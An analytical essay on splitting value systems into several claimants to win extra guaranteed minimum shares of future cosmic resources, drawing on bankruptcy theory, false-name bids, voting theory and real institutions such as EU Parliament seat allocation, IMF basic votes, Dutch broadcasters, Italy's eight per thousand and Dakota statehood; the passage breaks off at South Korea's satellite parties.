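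People who accept the same moral theory may still need different galaxies to create the futures they each consider ideal. Forethought describes "free parameters" in ethics, which are questions that a theory leaves open and that people may answer differently however long they reflect. Two classical utilitarians still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. Forethought thinks that if there are no objective moral facts, they have little reason to settle on the same answers. Each might then think the other's ideal future wastes most of what was possible.

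These differences are sincere and numerous. Five independent yes-or-no questions would divide utilitarianism into 32 versions, and ten would divide it into 1,024. Even with only 32 versions, giving each one 5% would require 160% of all resources.

The founders could instead compare how systems would use resources. They might count two systems as one if each would get at least 90% as much value from a galaxy run by the other as from one it ran itself. But this test doesn't sort systems into neat groups. Suppose some utilitarians differ only over how much wisdom to mix with bliss, and each loses 1% of a galaxy's possible value for every percentage point by which the mixture misses their ideal. People who want 10% wisdom pass the test with people who want 20%, and those who want 20% pass with those who want 30%, but those who want 10% fail with those who want 30%. Somebody has to decide where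 to divide the range, and the number of floors depends on that decision.

### How much a split gains

The incentive is easy to calculate under the additive rule. With $n$ systems and equal floors of $f$, a system of weight $w$ ends with $f + (1-nf)w$. If it splits into $k$ parts that share its weight, the list grows by $k-1$ entries and the residual shrinks by $(k-1)f$. The parts together get

$$kf + \big(1-(n+k-1)f\big)w$$

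and subtracting the original share leaves a gain of

$$(k-1)\,f\,(1-w)$$

In the invented case, total utilitarianism has a credence of 35% and a floor of 5%. If it splits into three, its share rises by 6.5 percentage points, from 33% to 39.5%. Common-sense flourishing loses 4 points, untouched nature 1.5 and the tradition of worship 1.

Small systems gain most from splitting because of the factor $1-w$. If the worshippers divide into three denominations, their share rises from 13% to 22%. The incentive to split is therefore strongest for the systems that floors are supposed to protect, and we can't assume that only large, aggressive systems would do it.

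A fixed pool limits the damage. If the founders set aside 20% and divide it equally among however many systems there are, a split leaves the residual alone and takes only from the other floors. The gain is then

$$F\left(\frac{k}{n+k-1}-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where $F$ is the size of the pool. Utilitarianism gains 5 points by splitting into three. It can never gain more than 15, because that is all the other systems' floors contain.

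The table gives utilitarianism's final share after it splits into equal parts. Under the advance rule, the result depends on whether the drafter rescales every share or exempts the floors so that each part keeps a full 5%.

| Parts | Additive, floors of 5% | Additive, fixed pool of 20% | Advance, all shares rescaled | Advance, floors exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 38% | 35% | 35% |
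| 7 | 52.5% | 42% | 35% | 35% |
| 14 | 75.3% | 44.5% | 51.9% | 70% |
| 17 | 85% | 45% | 56.7% | 85% |

With 5% floors, the table can't go beyond seventeen parts. Those parts and the other three systems make twenty, and twenty floors of 5% use up all the resources.

The advance rule still rewards splitting if the parts are small enough. If the utilitarians split into seven equal parts, each has a weight of 5%, which already meets the floor, so they gain nothing. If they split into fourteen, each has only 2.5%, and raising them all to 5% gives the utilitarians 70% of the total before any rescaling. Exempting the floors from rescaling, which earlier seemed a sensible way to make the guarantee strict, lets them keep the full 70%.

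But the safety of allowing up to seven parts depends on the parts being equal. The utilitarians could keep a weight of 34% in one body and register a splinter group with 1%. The floor raises the splinter to 5%, so together the two have 39%, or 37.5% after rescaling. This gains the utilitarians more than splitting into seven equal parts would. The advance rule therefore gives little protection unless the founders also limit how small a system can be.

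Under the additive rule with 5% floors, each extra part gains a system $f(1-w)$ whatever the others do, so every system that wants more resources has a reason to keep splitting. If all four split into five, their twenty floors take up all the resources. Each system then gets 25% regardless of credence, and nothing is left for the trustee to hold. With a fixed pool, a universal split does less harm. If all four split into three, each system's floors still total 5%. But if the worshippers alone refuse to split, their floor falls to 2%, so even systems that dislike splitting have a reason to do it.

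Satiable systems have little to gain from a second floor, because a 5% floor already satisfies them almost completely. Even for a system that needs a millionth of all resources to reach half of its maximum value, another 5% would add only about a thousandth of a percentage point. Scope-sensitive systems would probably do most of the splitting, and most of the losses would fall on other scope-sensitive systems.

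### Why no fixed minimum resists splitting

Changing the formula can't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a rule guarantees every recognised system at least a share $m$, however small its weight, and a system can divide into as many recognised parts as it likes. A system that would otherwise receive a share $x$ can then gain by splitting into more than $x/m$ parts, because together they are guaranteed more than $x$. With a minimum of 5%, splitting into seven parts guarantees a gain for a system with 33%. Lowering the minimum to a millionth only raises that number to about 330,000.

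This simple argument doesn't apply to a guarantee that shrinks as the list grows, because the guaranteed shares always total less than 100%. A slightly longer argument rules out such guarantees too. It assumes that the rule depends on weights and not on names, hands out all of the resources, never gives a negative share, and doesn't let any group change its total by merging or splitting.

Take any system with weight $w$ and imagine that all the others merge. Their total can't change, so neither can the share of the system that stayed out. That share must therefore depend only on the system's own weight, and we can write it as $s(w)$. Now let the system split into parts with weights $a$ and $b$. Since its total can't change either,

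$$s(a+b) = s(a) + s(b)$$

A system with all the weight gets everything, so $s(1)=1$. Two systems with half the weight each must then get half the resources each, three with a third each must get a third each, and so on, so the only possible rule is $s(w)=w$. Under this rule, a system with a weight of 0.001% gets 0.001% of the resources. Any rule that gives it a larger minimum will reward some group for merging or splitting.

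Economists have studied the same question for bankrupt firms, where creditors' claims take the place of weights. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, describe a firm that has 6 units of money left and owes three creditors 1, 3 and 3. One well-known rule divides the money as equally as possible without paying anyone more than they are owed, so the creditors get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If one of the large creditors transfers one unit of their claim to the small one, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and each creditor gets 2. Together, those two creditors now collect 4 instead of 3.5, and they can share the gain through a side payment. Proportional division would pay the pair about 3.43 both before and after the transfer, so they would have no reason to make it.

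Ju and colleagues assume a fixed list of claimants and look for rules under which no group can change its total by moving claims around among its members. They prove that each award must be the sum of two amounts. The first can depend on who the claimant is but not on how claims are distributed. The second is additive, so the amount for two claims combined equals the sum of the amounts for each. Under a mild condition that keeps awards from varying without limit, the second amount is proportional to the claim. Applied to income redistribution, the same mathematics leads to a flat tax combined with a lump sum for each person.

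The additive rule with equal floors has this form, with the floor as the lump sum. Once the list is closed to new entries, allied systems gain nothing by moving adherents or credence between them. The advance rule allows a small gain. With headcount weights, common-sense flourishing and total utilitarianism together end with 72.1%. If every utilitarian re-registered as a supporter of flourishing, and the empty utilitarian entry kept its floor, the two would end with 72.4%. This is a reason to prefer the additive rule when the list is closed, even though the additive rule rewards splitting more than the advance rule does when the list is open.

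The lump sum disappears if a claimant with no claim must get nothing. If there is also only one kind of claim and the rule distributes everything, only proportional division remains. Floors break the zero-claim requirement by design, since a system whose support has fallen to zero still keeps its 5%. Ju and colleagues also use their theorem to derive earlier results about proportional division by Barry O'Neill, who introduced this kind of bankruptcy problem, and by de Frutos, in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*.

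de Frutos considers merging and splitting directly, and treats rules that resist one separately from rules that resist the other. The bankrupt firm shows why they differ. Under the equal-payment rule, a creditor who is owed 3 can divide the claim into two claims of 1.5 and collect 3, which is more than the original 2.5. A rule that divides the losses equally has the opposite weakness. The firm is short by 1 unit, so each of the three creditors loses a third. If the two large creditors merge, there are only two creditors to share the loss, and the merged pair loses a half where it would have lost two thirds. A drafter who corrects for splitting can easily end up rewarding mergers.

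Stopping only the most blatant form of splitting, in which a system divides into identical copies, is just as demanding as stopping every form. In *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022) prove that proportional division is still the only rule immune to merging and splitting by identical claimants, as long as the claims are positive rational numbers. To extend the result to all claims, they add either continuity or the condition that a larger claim never brings a smaller award.

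The four invented credences show why identical pieces are enough. Split into pieces of 5%, they give flourishing eight pieces, utilitarianism seven, nature three and worship two. If the rule treats identical pieces alike, each of the twenty gets 5% of the resources. Recombining a system's pieces can't change its total, so the systems get 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, and the floors have no effect.

### False names and cloned candidates

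Auctions of galaxies, which might replace floors for distant resources, can also reward splitting. Makoto Yokoo and co-authors studied "false-name bids", in which one bidder uses several accounts. Suppose two galaxies are auctioned, and each winner pays the loss that their presence causes the other bidders. One bidder offers 8 for the pair and nothing for a single galaxy. A rival values each galaxy at 6. If the rival bids honestly under one name, it wins both and pays 8. If it bids 6 for each galaxy under a separate name, it still wins both, but each name pays only 2, for a total of 4. Each name pays 2 because, without it, the first bidder would win the pair and gain 8, while the other name would lose a galaxy worth 6.

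This auction gives bidders no reason to lie about what a galaxy is worth to them if each has only one identity, but honesty is no longer the best strategy for a bidder who can use several. Checking identities would solve the problem for people or companies, because it is usually possible to tell whether two accounts have the same owner. It is harder for value systems, because two utilitarian trustees could be different people with separate finances who want the same things.

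Voting theory has a matching standard, which Nicolaus Tideman called independence of clones. Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, and under a good voting method, adding clones of a candidate shouldn't change whether that candidate or one of its clones wins. Simple plurality can hurt clones by dividing a majority's votes between them, while some other methods help them. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B, 40 prefer B to A, and each voter's top choice gets a point. A wins by 60 to 40. Now add a copy of B that everybody ranks just below the original, and give 2 points for a top choice and 1 for a second. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and the copy gets 40, so B wins although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

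Several voting methods satisfy Tideman's standard. If delegates for the value systems vote on what to do with the residual, any of these methods would protect that vote from duplicate proposals. But such a method would not stop one system from collecting several floors by splitting, because no division with a guaranteed minimum can satisfy the equivalent standard for shares, as the twenty pieces show.

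### Copying people

Proportional floors resist splitting because a split only divides existing weight among several entries. Copying adherents, however, creates new weight. Suppose the founders divide a 20% pool by headcount. With eight billion people, each extra adherent brings a value system up to half a galaxy. After a thousandfold increase in population, a new adherent would still bring at least 25 million stars, far more than the resources needed to create a digital mind.

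A simple model shows how wasteful the competition could become. Suppose $n$ equally placed groups make copies at a constant cost, divide the pool in proportion to their numbers, and stop when one more copy would cost more than it brought in. Their total spending is then

$$\frac{n-1}{n}F$$

Four groups would together spend three quarters of the pool on copies, and each would still end up with a quarter of the pool before subtracting what it spent. Total utilitarians might not mind, since they would count happy copies as good in themselves. Preservationists, who want some of the universe left empty, would have to create huge numbers of people to keep their share.

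The equal basic income that Shulman and Bostrom consider has the same weakness, because each payment shrinks as digital minds multiply. If a government instead based payments on how much each recipient would benefit, the money would go to those who are cheapest to support, since the sum that gives a human a day of life would give a digital mind a year. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a society would have to favour humans over minds with at least equal moral status, restrict digital reproduction, or do some of both.

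Shulman and Bostrom test whether restrictions on digital minds would be fair by imagining that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Societies would surely respond, perhaps by issuing reproductive permits under a quota or requiring parents to post a bond large enough to support the child. If people could also make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions might require them to share their vote with the duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue that rules we would accept for humans with these powers may also be acceptable for digital minds that have them.

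Bostrom and colleagues say that a democracy whose members can copy themselves must deny some persons an equal vote, limit the creation of new persons, or let people buy influence by paying for copies. They mention inherited votes as one form of the first option. When a voter creates a new person, whether a copy, a custom-made mind or a child, the two divide the voter's existing voting rights. The total for each "clan" stays constant, so nobody gains influence by multiplying.

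The same rule would protect headcount floors. If the only utilitarian among 100 people made 99 copies, utilitarians would still have one hundredth of the headcount. But the rule would depart a long way from counting each person once. If every member of a clan made one copy in each of thirty rounds, each would end up with about a billionth of a vote. In ordinary families, if children also inherited the votes of parents who died, an only child could end up with two votes while each of four siblings had half a vote.

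Bostrom and colleagues report that Robin Hanson has suggested giving faster-running digital minds more votes. A hundred copies running at a hundredth of normal speed would then count for no more than one mind at normal speed, so making many slow, cheap copies would gain no extra votes. However, anyone who could afford faster hardware would get more influence. Setting floors this way would measure a value system's support largely by its computing power, which is a poor basis for a minimum meant to protect those who have little.

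Supporters could also raise a headcount by converting people instead of creating them. Bostrom and colleagues consider a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any unaided person into almost any position. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. The founders could ask for the same safeguard before counting a new adherent, although missionaries and their targets might disagree about who was qualified. Inherited votes don't protect against conversion, because converts bring votes they already have.

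### Remedies and their side effects

The next table again shows total utilitarianism split into three equal parts under the additive rule. Without a remedy, the split would raise its combined share from 33% to 39.5%.

| Remedy | Share after the split |
|---|---|
| The founders close the list before the split | 33% |
| The parts inherit one floor between them | 33% |
| Floors shrink with similarity, and the parts are 90% similar | 33.2% |
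| Floors shrink with similarity, and the parts are 50% similar | 34.6% |
| All floors come from a fixed pool of 20% | 38% |
| A system needs a weight of at least 5% to get a floor | 39.5% |

The founders could close the list of value systems on a fixed date, so that nobody could gain by splitting after it. But announcing the date in advance would cause a rush of splits before it. Choosing a date before anybody had heard of the scheme would prevent the rush, though it would favour traditions with good archives over views that people held without writing them down. If the founders kept a small reserve for newcomers, people could still gain by splitting, but only from that reserve.

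Closing the list also makes existing entries valuable. Utilitarians who couldn't register a new sect might take over a small registered one by joining it in large numbers and reinterpreting its doctrine, much as someone buys a shell company for its stock-market listing. Ju and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out. It shows that a group of systems can't raise its joint total by moving claims, but the utilitarians here add another system, with its floor, to their group.

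The founders could keep the list open but make floors inherited, so that each new system takes its floor from the one it left. Three utilitarian sects would then share a single 5% floor. Like inherited votes, this removes the reward for splitting without requiring anyone to judge motives. It seems the most promising remedy for views that clearly descend from a registered system.

If groups that split from a value system must share its floor, the outcome depends heavily on which systems are registered first. If the founders register three kinds of utilitarianism and one religion, the utilitarians keep three floors forever, while all future denominations of that religion share one. The rule would also have to fix in advance how a floor is divided, perhaps by the number who leave, because the remaining members may regard a dissenting minority as heretical and refuse it a share. Views that draw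 on several systems are harder to place. A movement that combined nature worship with utilitarian concern for animals could reasonably claim a share from several systems, and all of them could deny that it was theirs.

An entry threshold, or minimum weight, limits how finely a system can split. With a threshold of 5%, utilitarianism's 35% allows at most seven parts. Under the additive rule, though, splitting into seven still raises its share to 52.5% if the other systems stay whole. If every system splits as far as it can, flourishing has eight parts, utilitarianism seven, nature three and worship two. Their twenty floors use up all the resources, leaving the systems with 40%, 35%, 15% and 10% respectively, the same as under proportional division.

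Lower thresholds have to come with lower floors. If systems need a weight of at least $t$ to qualify, there can be at most $1/t$ of them, and their floors can't exceed a pool $F$ as long as

$$f \le Ft$$

With a 1% threshold and a 20% pool, no floor can be larger than 0.2%. A system that barely qualifies already has a 1% share by weight, so under the advance rule the floor would never change a final share. Under the additive rule, it would change the shares only slightly. Thresholds also encourage small systems to merge, as parties do in elections with a minimum vote share. If the weights followed headcount, a 5% threshold would exclude total utilitarians.

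**Discounts for similarity.** Another remedy makes the floors of similar systems smaller. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of systems $i$ and $j$, from 0 for systems with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones, and set

$$f_i = \frac{f}{\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

where the sum includes the system itself. Identical copies then share one floor, while completely different systems get a full floor each. If the parts of a system all have a similarity of $s$ to each other and none to anyone else, splitting can never raise their combined floors above $f/s$. At 90% similarity, even an unlimited number of parts would get only 11% more than a single floor.

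The formula is attractive because the founders don't have to decide whether two views are one system or two. They still have to measure similarity, and the free parameters make that difficult. Two classical utilitarians have nearly the same creed but might want completely different experiences to fill the universe. The founders would treat them as almost identical if they compared creeds, but if they compared preferred uses of a galaxy, a group could invent a small difference about the best experience and qualify for several nearly full floors.

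A discount also lets outsiders reduce another system's floor. Suppose a hostile group registers an imitation of the tradition of worship, and the founders judge the two to be 90% similar. The real tradition's floor falls from 5% to about 2.6%, and the imitators also get about 2.6%. The founders could give priority to the older system, but that would bring back the reliance on registration dates that the discount was meant to replace.

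The best protection against splitting may be a fixed pool with floors too small to be worth claiming twice. If each floor is a millionth of the resources, utilitarianism would need roughly 15,400 extra entries to raise its share by one percentage point. Nobody could register that many discreetly, and even a modest registration procedure would make it an enormous amount of work. A pool of 20% of the resources could hold 200,000 such floors before the founders had to make any of them smaller.

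This works well for satiable systems that a millionth nearly satisfies. Scope-sensitive systems would get almost nothing from the floors, so they would have to rely on their weight in the division of the residual. If the founders also want large floors for those systems, they probably need a short, closed list with inherited floors, and must accept that the first list will matter a great deal.

### Telling sincere division from strategic division

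Removing the reward for splitting is the simplest way to find out whether a group wants to separate for its own sake. If two halves of a system must share its old floor, they gain no resources by separating, so people who still want to separate presumably care about controlling their own part. This test doesn't require examining anyone's beliefs, but it works only under a rule that already makes splitting unprofitable.

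If groups that split can each claim a floor, a registrar would need evidence that their disagreement is sincere. A dispute that began centuries before the scheme is hard to fake. Past sacrifices are also evidence, as when two denominations have long paid for separate buildings though they could have shared one. But people who reflect for longer may well find new, sincere disagreements that have no such record. A registrar who relied on history alone would therefore treat most moral discovery as suspect.

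The registrar could also require each group to use its floor as it said it would. To see when this deters a pretence, suppose the utilitarians register a false offshoot and that its stated purpose is worth a fraction $q$ of their own best use of the same resources. The new floor is worth $qf$ to them, but it shrinks the residual and costs them $wf$. The pretence pays only if

$$q > w$$

Supporters of bliss with a credence of 35% would gain by posing as people who value a slightly different kind of bliss, but not by posing as people who want planets painted green. The test is weaker against small systems, because worshippers with a credence of 10% would gain from any false purpose worth more than a tenth as much to them as their own. The test also requires somebody to supervise how resources are used across billions of galaxies for a very long time.

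Cooperation between the parts is weaker evidence of a fake split than it seems. Value systems that only pretend to split would probably pool their floors as soon as they received them, but sincere allies might do the same. Two linear value systems can each get nearly twice as much by pooling if they find a use that suits both. A rule against pooling would stop the pretenders, but it would also prevent some of the most valuable trades available to everyone else.

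For an agent who is hedging, it hardly matters whether a split is sincere. If J discovers that utilitarians really disagree about pleasure, she should divide her credence in utilitarianism among their theories. But the discovery doesn't make utilitarianism as a whole more likely to be true, so she has no reason to raise its total share. Sincerity matters more among settled parties. Two communities that would use a galaxy in incompatible ways both need protection, and a single shared floor might be worth nothing to whichever community doesn't control it. But the other parties could still ask why they should give up resources because of a disagreement they had no part in.

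Advanced AI would make sincerity a much less useful test. Bostrom and colleagues expect that people might create digital surrogates designed to share their voting preferences. Someone could just as easily design twenty communities of minds, each sincerely devoted to a different faith but disposed to side with its creator whenever the residual was divided. All twenty would pass any honest examination of their beliefs, so the registrar would also need to know who made them.

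## What has happened where institutions mix minimum and proportional shares?

Several institutions give every member an equal minimum and divide the rest by size or support. Existing members have mostly kept their minimums. The disputes have been about who may join and who gives something up to make room. In two cases, people collected more by splitting a territory or a party. These institutions divide votes or yearly budgets rather than galaxies, but they show how people behave under such rules.

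### Seats in the European Parliament

The EU treaty gives each member state at least 6 and at most 96 seats in the European Parliament, which can have no more than 751 in total. Within those limits it requires "degressive proportionality", which means larger states get more seats but have more citizens per seat. For the 2024 to 2029 term, the European Council (2023) gave 96 seats to Germany and 6 each to Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta.

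In 2011 a committee of the Parliament asked a group of mathematicians for a formula that would end the bargaining over seats. The group's proposal, known as the Cambridge Compromise, closely resembles the additive rule. Grimmett, Laslier and colleagues (2011), in *The Allocation Between the EU Member States of the Seats*, recommend a base of 5 seats for every state, plus its population $p$ divided by a number $d$ that is the same for all:

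$$\text{seats} = \min\big(96,\ \lceil 5 + p/d \rceil\big)$$

The half-brackets mean that fractions round up, so even the smallest state gets 6. The value of $d$ is whatever makes the seats add up to 751. With the populations of the time, $d$ was 819,000.

| | Malta | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 412,970 | 81,802,257 |
| Base | 5 | 5 |
| Population divided by 819,000 | 0.5 | 99.9 |
| Seats after rounding and the cap | 6 | 96 |
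| Citizens per seat | 68,828 | 852,107 |
| Share of the EU's population | 0.08% | 16.3% |
| Share of seats | 0.8% | 12.8% |

Malta gets nearly ten times its share by population. The 27 bases take up 135 seats, or 18% of the chamber, close to the 20% that floors take in the invented case. Grimmett and colleagues suggest reading the base as recognizing the equality of states and the remaining seats as recognizing the equality of citizens. Mixed floors have the same two aims, with value systems in place of states.

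The group also considered a counterpart of the advance rule, which would divide seats by population and then raise any state below 6 to 6. On the 2011 figures, all seven states from Lithuania down to Malta would have had 6 seats, whereas with the base, Lithuania gets 10. The choice hardly affects Malta but matters a lot to slightly larger states. Grimmett and colleagues preferred the base because the alternative took too much from smaller states.

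Enlargement led the mathematicians to consider a fixed pool of seats for the minimums. With 27 members, the minimums took up 22% of the chamber, and each new state would raise that share. They favoured capping it. A cap of 25%, for example, would keep the minimum at 6 seats for up to 31 states and lower it to 5 for 32 to 37. They also discussed giving each of $n$ states a base of $135/n$ seats, which would keep the total for bases at 135 however many states joined.

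The Parliament did not adopt the formula. France would have gone from 74 seats to 85, while Portugal, the Czech Republic and Hungary would each have gone from 22 to 18. *Degressive Representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019–2024* (Pukelsheim and Grimmett, 2018) calls the losses of middle-sized states a major political obstacle. When the committee returned to the question in 2017, it wanted an allocation in which no state lost a seat. This was possible only because Britain's departure would free 73 seats. Pukelsheim and Grimmett complain that the final numbers came from haggling in private. The European Council later asked for a permanent method by the end of 2026, and in October 2025 the European Parliament's *Institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations* was still calling for one.

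Britain's departure from the EU also left a small reserve of seats. The European Parliament (2020) announced that 27 of Britain's 73 seats would go to existing members and 46 would be held for possible enlargement. Under the plan in the European Parliament's *Number of MEPs to be reduced after EU elections in 2019* (2018), the reserved seats could go to new members or remain empty. No country joined before the 2024 election, and the EU gave 15 of the reserved seats to 12 existing members.

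That left 31 seats in reserve, a third fewer than before, though no new country had yet joined. According to Subotić and Dimitrov (2026), in *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament*, the six Western Balkan countries would together be entitled to about 62 seats if they joined during the current term. Past accession treaties have allowed the Parliament to exceed its seat limit until the next election, after which existing members would have to give up seats. In the paper's simulation of those reductions, the 12 states return their 15 extra seats. Most of the other cuts fall on large and middle-sized states, and states near the guaranteed minimum lose nothing.

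Here too, a guaranteed base gives members an incentive to split. If Germany had been sixteen separate countries in 2011, the formula would have given them roughly 170 seats in total instead of 96. No member has tried this, probably because a country would lose far more by breaking up than it could gain in seats. Every existing member must also approve any new member.

Unlike galaxies, seats vary in value depending on how many the others have. Malta's six representatives need other members' votes to decide anything, but worshippers with 20,000 galaxies could build their temples without winning a vote. Population is also much easier to measure than credence, although Grimmett and colleagues note that countries define "resident" differently.

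### Equal votes at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives each member country the same number of "basic votes". Each country also gets votes in proportion to its quota, the amount it pays in. Quotas broadly follow the size of a country's economy.

The founders set basic votes in 1944 as a fixed number per country. If $n$ countries have $b$ basic votes each and quotas carry $Q$ votes in total, the basic votes make up a fraction of

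$$\frac{nb}{nb+Q}$$

As the world economy grew, members repeatedly raised $Q$ and left $b$ unchanged. If basic votes start at 10% of the total and quota votes then grow tenfold, basic votes fall to 1.1% of the total, even though no country has lost any votes. In an account of the reform, the IMF (2008) cites both this decline and the relative growth of other economies as reasons why poor countries' voting power had eroded.

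The 2008 reform tripled the IMF's basic votes, the first increase since the IMF's creation. It also included a mechanism to keep their share of all votes constant (IMF 2008). The agreed share is 5.502% (IMF 2010, quota table), which implies that basic votes had fallen to about 2% of all votes before the tripling. With roughly 190 members, each country's basic votes are now about 0.03% of all votes.

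Founders of a floor scheme would make the same mistake if they promised linear value systems a fixed number of galaxies instead of a percentage. A fixed number would be less of a problem for a satiable system, because a galaxy, unlike a vote, doesn't become less useful when somebody else acquires ten more.

Correcting the mistake took a long time. The amendment needed approval from three fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes, so any group with more than 15% could have blocked it. It took effect in March 2011, three years after the board recommended it, by which time 117 countries had ratified it (IMF 2011). The countries with large quotas had to consent to a smaller share of the votes. They may have agreed partly because they lost only three or four percentage points between them. Restoring a floor of 20% would have been much harder.

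Because the percentage is fixed, it also means that a new member's basic votes come from the other members' basic votes, not from the votes attached to quotas. If a member split in two, the other small members would therefore lose a larger proportion of their votes than large members would.

### Dutch broadcasters with a worldview

Public broadcasting in the Netherlands comes closer to a division among value systems. For much of the twentieth century, Dutch Catholics, Protestants and socialists each had their own schools, newspapers, clubs and broadcasters. NPO, the umbrella body for public broadcasting, still includes associations that represent social or religious movements, and others for groups such as the young or the elderly. An association qualifies by recruiting enough members. The threshold was 50,000 when two newcomers, Omroep Zwart and Ongehoord Nederland, reached it in 2022. Airtime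 also depends on membership, according to Dutch News' *Media minister plans to shake up NPO, cut public broadcasters* (2025).

Budget cuts in the 2010s led the government to require 21 public broadcasting organisations to merge into eight before 2016 (Kannekens, 2015, *State Secretary for Education, Culture and Science Publishes Plans for the Future*). Under a bill summarised by the European Audiovisual Observatory, half of the money would go to basic budgets, which would pay for a minimum number of hours on air, and the board of the umbrella body would distribute the other half for programmes.

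Two associations that merged would ordinarily have lost one of their basic budgets, just as two value systems that merge lose one of their equal minimum shares. The bill removed this penalty by giving a merged broadcaster twice the basic budget, and added a bonus. Six broadcasters merged into three, including KRO-NCRV, which joined a Catholic association with a Protestant one.

These mergers suggest that a drafter can reduce the number of claimants without forcing any of them to give up a guaranteed minimum. But Catholics and Protestants now share one organisation, which may be a concession that doesn't appear in the budget. The money also came with a threat of further cuts, so the mergers were only partly voluntary.

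Broadcasters for the smallest worldviews did worse. A special category had let religious and humanist broadcasters, including IKON and the Jewish Joodse Omroep, operate without qualifying by membership. The government abolished it in 2016, when legislators wanted to simplify the system. The humanist broadcaster, HUMAN, recruited members and survived as an association. Small religious minorities can't easily find 50,000 members, so their guaranteed minimum had depended on the special category.

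The bill envisaged six broadcasters, three merged and three independent, with new entrants attached to one of the six. Newcomers soon increased the numbers again, and by April 2025 there were eleven associations. The media minister, Eppo Bruins, wanted to group them into four or five to save on organisation, marketing and staff, while the government planned to cut €156 million from the budget. NL Times' *AVROTROS and PowNed to form first broadcasting house* (2025) reported that AVROTROS, itself formed by a merger, and the much younger PowNed announced the first of these groups within days. Dutch News' *Dutch public broadcasting system faces overhaul to cut costs* (2026) still listed eleven associations in January 2026.

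Each association needs its own managers and offices, so having many associations is expensive even if the total for programmes stays the same. Somebody would also have to manage each value system's floor, but the resources needed would be trivial compared with 20,000 galaxies. A larger difference is that the Dutch government sets the budget afresh and can rewrite the rules whenever it has a majority, whereas floors in distant galaxies might be impossible to take back.

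### Italy's eight per thousand

In Italy, 0.8% of income tax goes into a fund for religions and the state. There are now 12 beneficiaries, including the Catholic Church and the state, and each taxpayer can choose one. Apart from the state, only religious bodies that have an agreement with the government can appear on the form.

Most people don't sign. 9colonne explains that the government divides their part of the fund in the same proportions as the part belonging to those who do, which has a large effect. FIRSTonline gives figures from Italy's Court of Auditors for the choices made in 2011, and the remaining rows are easy to calculate from them.

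| | Share of taxpayers who chose it | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church | 37.93% | 82.28% |
| The state | 6.14% | 13.32% |
| All other beneficiaries | about 2% | 4.4% |
| No choice | about 54% | none |

About 46% of taxpayers made a choice, so the rule multiplied every beneficiary's support by about 2.2. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that only 40.74% chose in the figures for 2024, so each taxpayer who chose directed the money of about two and a half taxpayers. The Church received 68.59% of the fund that year.

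Italy's rule has no minimum share. A small church with 0.1% of the signatures gets 0.1% of the fund, and it would gain nothing by dividing into two churches. The main lesson for the scheme is that if founders divided the residual by headcount and most people named no value system, they would have to decide how to count those people. Following the choices of the people who did answer is simple, but it assumes that the rest would have chosen the same way. Some of them may have no view or may object to all the beneficiaries. The Daily Compass, a Catholic outlet, acknowledges that critics of the Church's public role strongly contest this part of Italy's system.

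Whether a group is recognized as eligible matters even more than the formula. Islam is the second-largest religion in Italy, but no Muslim body can receive money from the fund, partly because Muslims have not agreed on who should represent them, according to Crux (2024). A value system could be excluded in the same way. Total utilitarians have no governing body that could sign an agreement for them, and a tradition with many branches that disagree may find it harder to qualify than a small sect with one leader.

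The state also writes the rules of a fund from which it benefits. Introvigne, in *Is the successful Italian system of financial support for religions*, describes a 2025 dispute in which Cardinal Matteo Zuppi, the president of the Italian bishops' conference, accused the government of changing the fund's purposes and how it is allocated on its own, against the original agreement. The government replied that an earlier administration had altered the law and that the recent change was minor. Whichever side was right, the other beneficiaries had no obvious way to stop the change.

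### How Dakota became two states

Every US state has two senators whatever its population, so a territory that joins the Union as two states gets four. The Dakota Territory joined as two states in 1889.

There were 38 states at the time. The bill that admitted North and South Dakota also provided for Montana and Washington, so the four new states brought the Senate to 84 seats. The two Dakotas held 4 of those seats (4.8%), whereas a single Dakota would have held 2 of 82 (2.4%). Splitting nearly doubled Dakota's share, as we'd expect for a small claimant under equal minimum shares.

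The extra seats were a motive for the politicians in Washington. Republicans wanted more power in the Senate and pressed for division, according to *Early Settlement of North Dakota*, from the state history site North Dakota Studies. Democrats in the territory favoured admitting it whole. Prairie Public's *Dividing Dakota* (2026) describes how each party tried to admit only states that would support it. The Democrats had counted on Montana and New Mexico, but they settled for a bill that left New Mexico out after the Republicans won the presidency and Congress in 1888. The Republicans won all four Dakota seats (Gigafact, 2020).

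Many people in Dakota had their own reasons to separate. The historian Steven Bucklin told Time that the main factors were differences in trade routes and population between north and south. Another historian, Kimberly Porter, said that "the south half did not like the north half." The struggle over statehood had also lasted for years before the 1888 election gave Republicans the power to settle it. The Snopes fact-check *Was Dakota Territory Split Into 2 States To Get More Republican Senators?* also concludes that the split had several reasons.

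Most plausibly, local differences created the demand for two states, while the Senate seats helped determine whether and when Congress would grant it. A registrar who tested value systems for sincerity would have had to approve the Dakotas as two separate systems, since their disagreement was real and predated the bargain. But many territories have internal disagreements, and a party in power will recognize the ones that help it.

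As two states, the Dakotas also needed two governments and two capitals, and they could not quietly merge after the first vote in the Senate. A value system that registered a second branch would usually face much smaller burdens.

### South Korea's satellite parties

South Korea shows what can happen when splitting is easy. At the 2020 election, its National Assembly had 253 members from local districts and 47 from party lists. A reform before that election added compensation seats to the list section for parties that had won fewer districts than their vote share would suggest. The aim was to help small parties. Hwang's *How Does South Korea's New Election System Work?* explains that the reform also suited the ruling Democratic Party, which expected its opponents to lose influence.

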